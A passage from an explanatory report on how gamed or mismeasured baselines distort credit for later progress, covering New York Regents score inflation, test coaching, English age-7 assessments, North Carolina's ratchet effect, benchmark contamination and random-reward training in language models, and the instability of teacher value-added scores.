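High-school pupils in New York State must pass Regents Examinations in five core subjects to graduate. Until 2012, teachers marked their own school's papers. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million of these exams, which New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the important pass marks were 55 and 65.

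If teachers mark without regard to the pass mark, the number of pupils at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next. In New York, too few pupils scored just below each pass mark and too many scored at or just above it. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

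To measure the inflation, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and used it to predict how many pupils should have scored near them. They averaged the shortage below each pass mark and the surplus above it. By this estimate, teachers had lifted about 6 percent of all exams over a pass mark, and 44 percent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. An extra mark on an essay typically added four points to the final score, so a teacher could turn a 63 into a 67 by marking one essay slightly generously.

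State rules made such judgements easy. Teachers had to mark mathematics and science papers again if the first score was between 60 and 64, just below the pass mark. Even if they were only correcting mistakes, they were not looking for mistakes that had helped pupils just above the pass mark. In mathematics and science, almost all the surplus scores were exactly at the pass mark. The tests that younger pupils in the city took, which the state marked centrally, showed no such pattern.

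Dee and colleagues think most teachers lifted scores to spare pupils the consequences of a narrow fail. Pressure on schools does not seem to have been the cause. Teachers were already lifting scores before the federal and city accountability systems began, and did so at a higher rate then. In an experiment that offered schools bonuses partly for better Regents results, teachers lifted 44 percent of near misses at schools without the bonus and 41 percent at schools with it.

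The inflation ended quickly once the rules changed. After newspapers exposed the pattern in early 2011, the state banned the second marking. In 2012 the city tried central marking by teachers from other schools for about half of its high schools, and in 2013 it extended this to all of them. The table shows the percentage of June exams just short of 65 that teachers raised to that mark.

| Year | Rule change | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
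|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | None yet | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| 2011 | No second marking | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| 2012 | Central marking in trial schools | 0.4 | 12.3 |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | None detectable | None detectable |

The ban on second marking removed most of the inflation, and central marking removed the rest. Nobody knows whether central marking would have been enough by itself, because New York never tried it without the ban.

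The reforms also let the researchers estimate how a lifted score affected a pupil. They compared pupils who scored near the pass mark with pupils who passed comfortably, before and after the change. A lifted score raised the chance of graduating within four years by 16.7 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, although this estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

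Retakes provide firmer evidence of lost learning. Pupils who failed after the reforms usually studied and tried again, and some then scored well above the pass mark. Having a score lifted made a pupil 70 percentage points less likely to retake the exam within two years, and 14 percentage points less likely to reach 75 or more in that time. The teacher of the next mathematics course would therefore receive some pupils who had missed a useful second attempt at algebra. She would be worse off still if her evaluation used only passes and fails, because recording a 62 as a 65 changes the score by only three points but turns a fail into a pass.

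Scores can be inflated in this way even when outsiders mark the papers. In England, an outside agency marks the national tests that children take at the end of primary school, before they move to new teachers. Until 2007 it rechecked papers that fell up to three marks short of a level, but not papers just above the line. IZA World of Labor reports that in 2007 the share of pupils above the highest threshold in the language test was about three percentage points more than the smooth trend predicted. In 2008, after the government abolished the rechecks, the excess was less than one percentage point. Every marker may have followed the rules honestly, but the rechecks corrected errors that had kept pupils below a level and not errors that had lifted them above it, so the errors no longer cancelled out.

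Staff can also inflate scores by putting too little effort into testing. In Italy, local teachers supervise and mark the national primary-school tests. Pupils in the south outscore those in the north, although other evidence suggests that northern pupils achieve more. Researchers attribute the south's higher scores to more manipulation there, some of it by staff who did not bother to follow the testing rules.

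### Coaching for one particular test

Pupils' scores can also overstate what they know of a subject if they have practised too narrowly for the test. The answers are the pupils' own and the marking is fair, so erasure counts and central marking won't reveal the problem. Researchers look for it with an audit test, which covers the same subject but carries no consequences and is not one the school has been preparing for.

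*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports such a comparison in a large, poor urban school district that the researchers agreed not to name. Up to 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 randomly chosen schools.

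In mathematics, the median school scored a grade equivalent of 4.25 on Test C in 1986, the level of an average fourth-grader between two and three months into the school year. When Test B replaced Test C, the median fell to 3.7, partly because the new test's national comparison group was more recent and harder to beat. By 1990 the median on Test B had risen to 4.3, but pupils who took the old Test C that year scored only 3.83, about four months below the 1986 pupils. The recovery on Test B did not carry over to Test C, although both tests covered the same subject in the same format.

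About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. After adjustment for the different comparison groups, the median pupil scored seven academic months lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, a drop from the 67th percentile nationally to the 51st. In vocabulary the gap was two months. Reading showed no gap in grade equivalents and a small one in percentiles, so the case for inflation in reading scores is much weaker.

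Low effort on a test that didn't count is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind and again no consequences, and those pupils did almost as well as on the official test, within one academic month in every subject. The result also shows how hard this inflation is to catch, because new questions in a familiar style did not expose it and only a different test did. The researchers also wrote their own test, which matched Test B in content but included open-ended questions, and adjusted its scores for difficulty using pupils in two other districts. Pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading.

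*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that this research does not identify the district or the tests. The objection is fair, because outsiders cannot check whether Test B simply suited the local curriculum better. The researchers had little choice, since another district withdrew just before testing for fear of being identified. Their comparison over time also partly answers the curriculum concern, because the district had done better on Test C when that was the test that counted. Still, these were preliminary results from one grade in one district.

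The variation between schools matters more to the next teacher than the average, because that teacher's score depends on a comparison with colleagues. In this district, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, and one of them scored more than three years lower. Another five did better on Test C. Some of the extreme gaps may come from Test B stretching out high scores, but a fourth-grade teacher who received pupils from one of the heavily coached schools would have started at a serious disadvantage.

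Coached pupils keep some of what they learn. *Cramming* (2021) examines a rule that let pupils who failed an exam retake it soon afterwards, which gave schools a strong reason to prepare them for the retake. These pupils scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, and about 30 percent of the gain remained a year later. If the retake score became the baseline, the next teacher's target for each of these pupils would rise by 0.098 (0.7 × 0.14), but the pupils would have kept only 0.042 of the gain (0.3 × 0.14). The teacher would lose the difference, 0.056, which is a little over half of what she would lose if an earlier teacher had faked the same gain.

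### False points, lost learning and the next teacher

A false record and a real loss of learning both lower the next teacher's value-added score, but they can affect different teachers. Atlanta's inflated 2009 results were the baseline for the children's 2009–10 teachers. The spring 2010 test was free of cheating, so it gave the next year's teachers an accurate baseline. Yet in 2010–11 the pupils whose 2009 results had been inflated scored 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations lower in reading than others with the same 2010 score. A value-added model would have counted that shortfall against their new teachers, who had no warning of it.

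An honest test at the hand-off solves only part of the problem, because it does not show whether a pupil has missed a year of extra help or has gaps in knowledge that will make the next year's work harder than the score suggests. In Atlanta, the gap in reading opened within a year and then stayed about the same size, so the first teachers after the honest test would have taken most of the blame.

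These studies measure how far results were inflated and, in Atlanta and New York, what happened to the pupils. None measures the error in the next teacher's score. IZA World of Labor says manipulation can strongly distort measures of progress between stages of education, but it doesn't estimate the size of the distortion, and no published study appears to have done so.

In the Chicago classrooms most likely to have cheated, reading scores were about 14 points too high. If 0.7 of any lead carries over in Chicago as well, a teacher who received a whole class of those pupils would seem to fall short by about 10 points, or two-thirds of a normal year's gain. The pupils usually scattered across several classrooms, though, so each new teacher's apparent shortfall would have been smaller.

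To measure the error directly, researchers would have to calculate the next teachers' value-added twice, once from the false scores and once from honest ones. Jacob and Levitt had both kinds of score for the retested classrooms, but their main data did not identify teachers. Atlanta's records link pupils to classrooms, and subtracting the wrong-to-right erasures from each child's 2009 total gives a rough idea of the child's unaided score. That would miss any help given before or during the test but would be enough for a first estimate.

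## Baselines that read too low: unearned credit for the later stage

A baseline can also read too low, which gives the next stage credit for things the pupils or the AI model could already do. Whoever runs the next stage rarely complains about such errors, because they benefit from them.

### Marks at age seven in England

Most children in England attend a single primary school from age four to eleven, but a minority go to an infant school until they are seven and then move to a junior school. For years, the government used each child's assessment at seven as the baseline for judging progress up to eleven. Infant schools had reason to want high marks at seven, because those were their final results, and junior schools had no say in the baselines they inherited. All-through primaries had reason to want low marks, because the marks set the target for their own next four years.

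Junior schools complained that infant schools marked too generously, and the figures seemed to support them. FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses English school data, found that pupils made poor progress in junior schools, between seven and eleven, and suspiciously good progress in infant schools, between five and seven. But from five to eleven, children who went to separate infant and junior schools did no better or worse than children in all-through primaries. Infant schools across the country are unlikely to be unusually good while junior schools are unusually bad by just enough to cancel it out, so the marks at seven are the more likely explanation.

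Until 2003, outsiders marked the age-7 tests, and infant schools scored only slightly higher than all-through primaries. The gap widened sharply after teachers began assessing their own pupils. FFT Education Datalab found that the primaries had started giving lower marks, above all to strong pupils, and found little sign that infant schools had started giving higher ones. Primary teachers became cautious about awarding Level 3, the grade for high attainers. The government's formula set the same target for a child who had only just reached Level 3 as for one who was well past it.

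The researchers also looked at infant schools that became part of all-through primaries. Pupils at these schools had made unusually good progress between the ages of five and seven, but this faded after the change. This is good evidence that incentives affect marking, but it doesn't show which schools had been marking wrongly. A merger removes a reason to mark generously and creates a reason to mark harshly, and either change would lower the marks.

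Later exam results have the same limitation. In a follow-up, FFT Education Datalab compared pupils' total points across ten subjects at 16. Pupils from infant schools, or from the "first schools" that some areas have instead, scored two to three points lower than pupils from primaries with the same marks at seven. Yet the overall averages were almost identical, at 49.2 and 48.9, and pupils from similarly deprived neighbourhoods did about equally well whichever type of school they had attended. At seven, 13 percent of the infant and first-school pupils had averaged Level 3 or higher, against 8 percent in the primaries. So the two groups were probably about equally able at seven, and one set of teachers had marked higher than the other. The follow-up leaves open whether primaries had marked low, infant schools had marked high, or both.

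The case against the primary schools rests mainly on what happened after 2003 and on the assumption that the external marks were correct. Teachers may also have marked low without intending to gain from it. Dylan Wiliam, a professor of educational assessment who commented on the first analysis, pointed out that Level 3 was supposed to mean the same thing at any age, even though the curriculum differed by age. A teacher who also saw eleven-year-olds working at Level 3 might honestly expect more of a seven-year-old.

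Some arithmetic shows why junior schools would suspect the wrong schools. About a tenth of state schools that teach this age group are infant or first schools. Suppose they also teach a tenth of the children, and that every primary marks low enough to reduce its pupils' predicted results at eleven by one point. The government compares each school with the national average, which mostly reflects primaries' results. Each primary therefore looks only 0.1 points better than it should, while each junior school looks 0.9 points worse. (This is the earlier bias formula with a negative δ.) The primaries' gain is barely noticeable, so a junior school that sees a large shortfall in its own results would naturally blame the school that sent it the children.

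The actual gap at age 11 was about one point on the test's scale in both reading and mathematics, according to FFT Education Datalab. It shrank by more than half when the researchers used the age-5 assessment as the baseline. The remaining gap could reflect a real difference between the schools, or it could arise because the age-5 assessment is a cruder measure of ability.

*Measuring progress in primary schools* (Department for Education, 2018) set out a plan to measure primary schools' progress from a new assessment in the reception year, soon after children start school. The age-7 marks would then drop out of the calculation, just as the middle values cancel when an evaluator adds up the credits of successive stages. A school would gain nothing by marking low at age seven. But it would still give the new assessment itself, so the incentive to record a low starting point would move to age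 four.

The change did not solve the junior schools' problem. Officials considered judging them on progress since reception, but school representatives objected that this would hold them responsible for years before the children arrived. Keeping compulsory age-7 assessments only for split schools also seemed unfair. The department instead decided that infant, junior and middle schools would have to show progress with their own evidence.

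Using an earlier baseline can also lower other schools' scores. In 2023, FFT Education Datalab tested the age-5 assessment as a substitute for missing age-7 marks. This brought junior and middle schools closer to primaries, but more than 1,000 schools would have dropped by at least two points. Schools with many disadvantaged pupils tended to lose, because those pupils fall further behind at each stage and measuring from age 5 includes more of that decline.

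### Holding back to keep the next target low

Schools can also lower a future baseline by teaching less. If this year's results set next year's target, a very good year makes the next bonus harder to earn. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect, because the target moves up with each success.

Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, looked for it in North Carolina, which introduced a bonus scheme in the 1996–97 school year. The principal and all the teachers in a school received money if its average scores beat a target based on the same pupils' earlier scores. In simplified form:

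target this year = α × score last year

An extra point of real learning this year raises next year's target by α. It also raises next year's score by γ, because pupils keep part of what they learn, so the target becomes harder to beat by α − γ. If the two are equal, the school gains nothing by holding back. If α is 0.9 and γ is 0.7, each point of learning the school withholds makes next year's target easier to beat by 0.2 points. A school that could mark its pupils one point too low would do much better, because its target would fall by 0.9 points and the pupils would have learned just as much.

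Older theories of the ratchet effect assumed that workers always face targets that rise with their past performance, and that they hold back equally every year. That is hard to detect, because a badly designed target could reduce effort in the same way. Macartney's test compares schools that pupils leave at different grades. When a school ends at grade 5, the middle school that takes its pupils inherits the higher target created by good fifth-grade teaching. A school that runs to grade 8 keeps its pupils and has to beat that target itself, so its fifth-grade teaching should suffer more.

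Macartney compared fifth-grade scores in the two types of school before and after the scheme began, then subtracted the same comparison for fourth grade. This removes lasting differences between the schools and trends that affect both grades alike. After the scheme began, fifth-graders in schools ending at grade 5 gained 4.7 to 5.9 percent of a standard deviation relative to those in schools running to grade 8, and 3.9 to 5.6 percent relative to those in schools ending at grade 6. For comparison, Macartney cites estimates that teachers account for 8 to 15 percent of a standard deviation in test scores. Some principals also moved their better teachers between grades, but differences in effort seemed to explain more than half of the effect.

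Macartney inferred effort from test scores, so it is hard to assign blame, as in the English case. The longer schools may have held back in grade 5, which would depress their baseline. But the shorter schools may also have coached their fifth-graders harder for the test, knowing that another school would have to deal with gains that faded, which would inflate theirs. Both explanations fit a scheme that lets one school pass its target to another.

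If schools really withheld effort, the low baseline would be accurate and a retest would confirm it, because the pupils had learned less. Part of the schools' later credit would come from teaching they had postponed.

### Memorised answers that a base model does not give

AI developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Developers then improve this base model with further training. In one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program rewards those whose final answer is correct. Researchers usually credit this later stage with the rise in the model's score on a standard test over the base model's score.

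Pre-training text often includes questions and answers from the tests later used to evaluate the model (data contamination). If the base model already gives the memorised answers, its starting score is too high. But a model can also retain traces of an answer without giving it when asked. Later training may then lead the model to give that answer, making it seem as if the model learned it during that stage.

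Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, produced this effect on purpose. They pre-trained four small models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 families on a further 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version of each model was trained on clean text. The other was also trained on five copies of two tests, one in school mathematics and one in programming, within the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated versions' scores rose sharply, then fell back as training continued, and ended about the same as those of the clean versions.

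The researchers then trained both copies on clean practice problems, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning. The contaminated copies pulled ahead again, by more than two points in almost every case and by four in one. An evaluator who saw only the contaminated model would credit those points to the later training. Nobody has published this comparison for teachers, with the same later stage measured from both a clean start and a contaminated one.

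The gaps are small, and their error bars do not include variation between training runs. Some of the extra credit may also be earned. After training on worked solutions, the contaminated copies did better only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on similar tests that had not leaked, which suggests that the leaked questions were partly useful practice.

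### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

The best-known dispute about such hidden knowledge concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of the apparent benefit of training did not depend on that information.

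Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that a Qwen2.5 model had already seen the MATH-500 test. They gave it the first 60 percent of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8 percent and answered 2.4 percent correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none and answered only 2 percent correctly. That contrast is hard to explain without memorisation.

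Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, each with a fixed number of steps, and trained the model on them. The model improved steadily when the rewards were correct. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model recall memorized MATH-500 answers.

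The second experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than the first. The new problems had long decimal answers, which the model almost never got exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers instead of the usual pass or fail. The new problems also required long chains of arithmetic, whereas MATH-500 covers many kinds of mathematics. A training method could fail on one and succeed on the other for reasons unrelated to leaks.

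In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the model's retrieval of memorized MATH-500 answers to layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening particular units there, they could increase or reduce the model's reliance on leaked answers. Training with misleading rewards also made the model more confident of the correct MATH-500 answers, even as it became worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama showed neither pattern. The researchers counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the model may have learned to work out some of those questions or to answer them in the right format.

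### Rival explanations for the random-reward gains

Shao and colleagues had a different explanation, based on clipping. To keep training stable, the training algorithm limits how far each update can change a token's probability, typically to 20 percent above or below its old value. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping doesn't stop it from rising. Over many random updates, the model may drift towards whatever it already tended to do.

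Shao and colleagues argue that one such habit was useful for Qwen2.5-Math. The model often reasoned by writing a short computer program, even though it could not run the program. Random rewards increased the share of answers containing such programs from 65 to over 90 percent. Llama3 and OLMo2 often did not gain from random rewards, perhaps because they lacked a habit worth strengthening. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler setting. Given two equally good options, the algorithm came to favour the one it had chosen more often at the start.

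Clipping and memorisation can both contribute to the improvement, since a model already tends to produce answers it half remembers. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. The model often still improved with clipping switched off, and switching it on sometimes made the results worse. These results are strong evidence against clipping as the main cause of the improvement.

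Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of a model's G answers to a problem are correct, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, it is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. However, accurate rewards would have given a total push towards correct answers of exactly the same size, so random rewards on average cancel all of it, for weak and strong models alike. The smaller damage helps explain why training is steadier in strong models, but not why they improve.

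In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a strong version of Llama that had been trained on a better model's outputs rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training, before the training broke down. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model did not gain in the same way, even though it too may have seen the test, so leaked answers do not guarantee a gain. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and the model it learned from showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorization could still explain Llama's gain.

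*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against a purely memory-based explanation. It used newly generated arithmetic word problems, whose answers could not have leaked, and versions of the OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its training. A version from the end of general pre-training started at 2.5 percent and gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later version, saved after the developers had begun adding more specialised text, started at 13.5 percent and gained 26.8 points with random rewards.

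The researchers also trained both versions on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7. The difference must lie in the models themselves, not in how many correct answers happened to receive a reward. Mao and colleagues argue that the later version had skills it did not yet use reliably.

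In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with meaningless strings of tokens. One version of OLMo-2 still improved from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent on real problems when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the answer on a marked line. Without that instruction, no run got above 23 percent. The model had no problems to solve during this training, so it may mainly have learned how to set out a solution. The researchers accept that the gains could reflect something as shallow as a more reliable way of producing answers.

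Learning the expected format can account for much of a model's improvement. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting its answer in the right form, whether or not it was correct. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 36.6 to 51.6, compared with 53.0 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Most of the improvement came in the first 15 training steps. When the researchers also rewarded answers of moderate length, the method worked on Llama and Mistral models and on tests published after Qwen2.5, so memorized test answers cannot explain all of the improvement.

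There is good evidence that memorization plays a large part in Qwen2.5's gains on MATH-500, but it plays little or no part in OLMo-2's gains on new problems. In both cases the base model's score understated what a little training could bring out, though only OLMo-2's gains carry over to new problems.

### Subtracting the random-reward gain

Subtracting one gain from the other leaves 7.7 points, about 38 of the 500 problems. An error in the base score doesn't affect this difference, because both gains start from that score. But crediting the 7.7 points to what Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from correct rewards depends on other assumptions that may not hold.

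The subtraction assumes that training with correct rewards brings out the same hidden answers as training with random rewards, and then adds something new. But correct rewards might bring out more of them, because a remembered answer is usually right and therefore rewarded. Part of the 7.7 points would then also come from memory. Correct rewards might also teach the model to solve some of the problems whose answers random rewards only helped it remember. The subtraction would then remove learning that should be credited to the training.

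It also treats the whole random-reward gain as unearned, which is reasonable for memorised answers but much less so for OLMo-2's 26.8 points on new problems. A developer could fairly subtract those points when asking whether accurate rewards were necessary, but should count them when asking whether the training improved the model.

A single random-reward run is not a reliable basis for deciding how much to subtract. Mao and colleagues' average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of eight runs, which reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Across twelve versions of OLMo-2 from later in its training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Developers who use a random-reward run as a routine check would need several.

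### Starting scores that researchers measured too low

Sometimes the base model could already give the right answers, but the researchers didn't test it properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu took seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the starting scores in each with the model developers' own figures or with standardised tests. Most of the papers had reported starting scores well below those figures. In quite a few cases, a trained model reported as an improvement scored lower than the properly tested base model.

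These baselines read too low because some researchers had used an unsuitable prompt or sampling setting, cut off long answers, or used a program that failed to find the answer in the model's text. Xin and colleagues list the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, at 60.1 percent on MATH-500 with a limit of about 3,000 tokens per answer, and at 88.1 percent with about 8,000. If a researcher used the short limit before training and the long one after, the training would seem to add 28 points even if it did nothing.

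Wu and colleagues found this problem in the Qwen experiments. Researchers often wrap each question in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's text. Base models have not been trained to use one, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much worse with the template than without. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could already reach without the template. Members of Shao's team later found that changing the prompt also raised the score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a 19.4 percent improvement on MATH-500 over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. If that means percentage points, as in the team's other results, it is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards.

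In Chandak and colleagues' comparison, some of the official scores came from prompts that included a few worked examples, while the trained models had none. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to a prompt, which takes almost no effort. The comparison is a fair test of whether the training is worth doing, but it makes the original researchers' error look larger than it was.

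Other testing faults can have a similar effect. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that many reported gains come partly from giving the trained model a larger computing budget than the base model. Training can also turn refusals into confident guesses, which raise the score when they are right.

In these papers, as in England's all-through primaries, the people being judged on improvement measured their own starting points, and a low one made their work look better. Nothing suggests that they understated it deliberately. But researchers have a strong reason to look for bugs when a result is disappointing after training, and much less reason when the base model scores badly.

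### When contamination adds credit and when it costs credit

The effect of contamination on a later stage's credit depends on when the memorised answers start to count. Suppose that a clean model solves 40 of 100 test problems before reinforcement learning and 60 afterwards, so that the training deserves credit for 20. Now suppose that the answers to 30 of the problems, no easier or harder than the rest, had leaked into pre-training:

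| Memorised answers | Score before | Score after | Credit for the later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Given before and after | 58 | 72 | 14 |
| Given before, forgotten afterwards | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| Given only afterwards | 40 | 72 | 32 |

If the baseline does not reveal contamination but later training brings it out, the later stage gets credit it did not earn. Here, that makes the training look 60 percent more effective than it was. Contamination that already raises the baseline score has the opposite effect. The later stage gets too little credit because, even if the model forgets nothing, training cannot raise its score on problems it already answers from memory.

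Experiments have produced both kinds of error. The small models that Kocyigit and Yildirim contaminated are close to the last row. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a case like the third row. Some small models pre-trained on many copies of a mathematics test became worse at predicting its solutions after further training on separate practice problems. But the same kind of training helped on altered versions of the test problems in 14 of 17 conditions. The models had become better at mathematics while forgetting the leaked solutions, and their results on the leaked test reflected only the forgetting.

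Repetition helps determine whether contamination shows in the baseline. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted test questions into pre-training between four and 144 times each. More copies raised the model's score further. The effect faded as training went on, but for questions that appeared 144 times it was still detectable after a long period of further training. A few early copies are therefore more likely to give the later stage false credit, while many copies are more likely to take credit away from it.

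The way researchers prompt the base model can also lead them to give reinforcement learning too little credit or too much, even with the same model and test. Without a chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already answer more than half of MATH-500 from incomplete questions, so its starting score would have included much of the contamination. With the template, it scored far lower, and some of those memorised answers probably stayed hidden until training brought them out.

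## Unstable estimates and biased assignment: errors that look like gaming

A teacher's value-added score can fall sharply even if nobody upstream gamed anything. Her pupils may have had an unlucky test day, she may have had a bad year, or the school may have given her children who were harder to teach than their records suggested. These things happen often enough that a low score is weak evidence of a false baseline.

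### How far scores move from one year to the next

McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Intertemporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, measured this movement among mathematics teachers in five large Florida school districts. They estimated each teacher's effect separately for each school year from 2000–01 to 2004–05. For most of the analysis they used a test that had no bearing on school grades, teachers' pay or pupils' promotion, so schools had little reason to cheat on it. Even so, the correlation between teachers' estimates in consecutive years was only 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. About a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were there again the next, and about a tenth had dropped to the bottom fifth. Teachers who started in the bottom fifth moved up about as much.

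McCaffrey and colleagues split each estimate into three parts:

estimate = lasting effect + change particular to that year + sampling error

Sampling error comes from chance variation in individual pupils' scores, so it shrinks as a teacher has more pupils. For teachers with fewer than five pupils, the average standard error was between 0.46 and 0.92 standard deviations of pupils' scores, at least twice the spread of mathematics teachers' effects in Washington. The researchers therefore left out teachers with fewer than 15 pupils in a year. Among the remaining teachers, sampling error still accounted for 30 to 60 percent of the variation in the estimates.

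The yearly change covers anything that affects a whole class for one year. A disruptive child may join, the test may happen to suit what the teacher emphasised, or the teacher may teach better that year. The yearly change made up about half of the variation left after removing sampling error in elementary schools, and about 30 percent in middle schools. Changes in teachers' experience, qualifications and training explained almost none of it.

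McCaffrey and colleagues think much of the yearly change is real, partly because the output of salespeople and baseball players varies about as much. The comparison shows that such variation is normal, but other people can also cause a salesperson's bad year. The Florida data do not distinguish a teacher who taught worse from one who had a difficult class.

Instability on this scale leads to many wrong judgements. Schochet and Chiang, in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, calculated how often a value-added system would misjudge teachers in the upper elementary grades. When the system compares a teacher with the average, the likely error rate is about 35 percent with one year of data and 25 percent with three. The overall false positive and false negative rates are lower, at 20 percent with one year and 10 percent with three. These figures come from statistical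 formulas because teachers' true abilities are unknown, so the ratings can't be checked against them.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

More years of data help because sampling errors and yearly changes tend to cancel out. McCaffrey and colleagues measure the benefit with a stability coefficient, the share of the variation in estimates that comes from lasting differences between teachers:

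stability = L / (L + (Y + S) / n)

L, Y and S are the variances of the lasting effect, the yearly change and the sampling error, and n is the number of years in the average. In Florida's elementary schools, stability averaged 0.45 with two years of data and about 0.55 with three. Those figures imply a stability of roughly 0.29 with one year. In middle schools, stability was 0.56 with two years and 0.66 with three.

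The formula treats everything that recurs as part of the lasting effect. If a teacher inherits inflated scores every year, or always gets the pupils whom other teachers find difficult, the error goes into L and looks like a lasting weakness in her teaching. Averaging ten years of such results would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

Shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, also fails to remove a recurring error, and it protects the teacher less as evidence accumulates. In the earlier example, an average elementary teacher loses 0.175 standard deviations every year to inflated baselines. A shrinkage method based on the Florida figures would multiply her estimate by 0.29 after one year, so her expected score would be minus 0.05. After three years the multiplier would be 0.55 and her expected score minus 0.10. The method gives her estimate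 more weight because her results agree, but they agree because they share the same error.

Stable scores can be a sign of bias. McCaffrey and colleagues compared models that subtract last year's score with models that estimate how much of last year's score carries over, as Washington's did. The second kind gave more stable estimates, with year-to-year correlations higher by 0.10 to 0.14 in elementary schools and by about 0.23 in middle schools. Both kinds were applied to the same teachers, so real differences between teachers can't explain the extra stability. They concluded that some of it came from schools assigning stronger pupils to the same teachers year after year, which a single earlier score did not fully capture. An evaluator who chose a model for its consistency could therefore choose the more biased one. Subtracting last year's score seems less vulnerable to this bias, but any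 false points in that score then count in full against the next teacher.

### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade gains

Schools rarely assign pupils to classes at random. A principal may give restless children to a teacher who handles them well, and some parents push for a particular classroom. A value-added model can adjust for earlier scores, poverty and disability, but not for what the principal knows about a child but never records. If that knowledge also helps predict how much the child will learn, the teacher's estimate will partly reflect which pupils the principal assigned, not just how well the teacher taught them.

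Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, devised a placebo test for this problem. He used three common value-added models and North Carolina data to estimate the "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on their pupils' fourth-grade gains. Fifth-grade teachers cannot change what their pupils learned the year before, so the estimated effects should have been close to zero. They were large in all three models, so each model failed the test.

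The most likely reason is that schools had sorted pupils in ways related to their fourth-grade progress. Suppose a principal puts the children who improved most in fourth grade into one fifth-grade class. In the placebo test, their new teacher will appear to have caused that improvement. Some of it was luck and will not last, so when the same model is applied to fifth grade, its predictions for her pupils will be too high and its estimate of her effect too low. Her pupils' baseline is inflated much as it would be if someone had altered their answer sheets.

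Goldhaber and Chaplin, in *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, found that the placebo test produced large and implausible effects even when pupils were assigned to classrooms at random. They also showed that the test can detect sorting that doesn't bias a model's estimates, because the model may already account for whatever the school sorted on. Kinsler (2012), in *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models*, found that the test performs poorly in small samples. With about twenty pupils per teacher, good luck among a few pupils can look like an effect.

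A failed placebo test is therefore a reason to investigate how a school forms its classes, but it does not measure how much anyone's score was distorted.

### The dispute over teachers who switch schools

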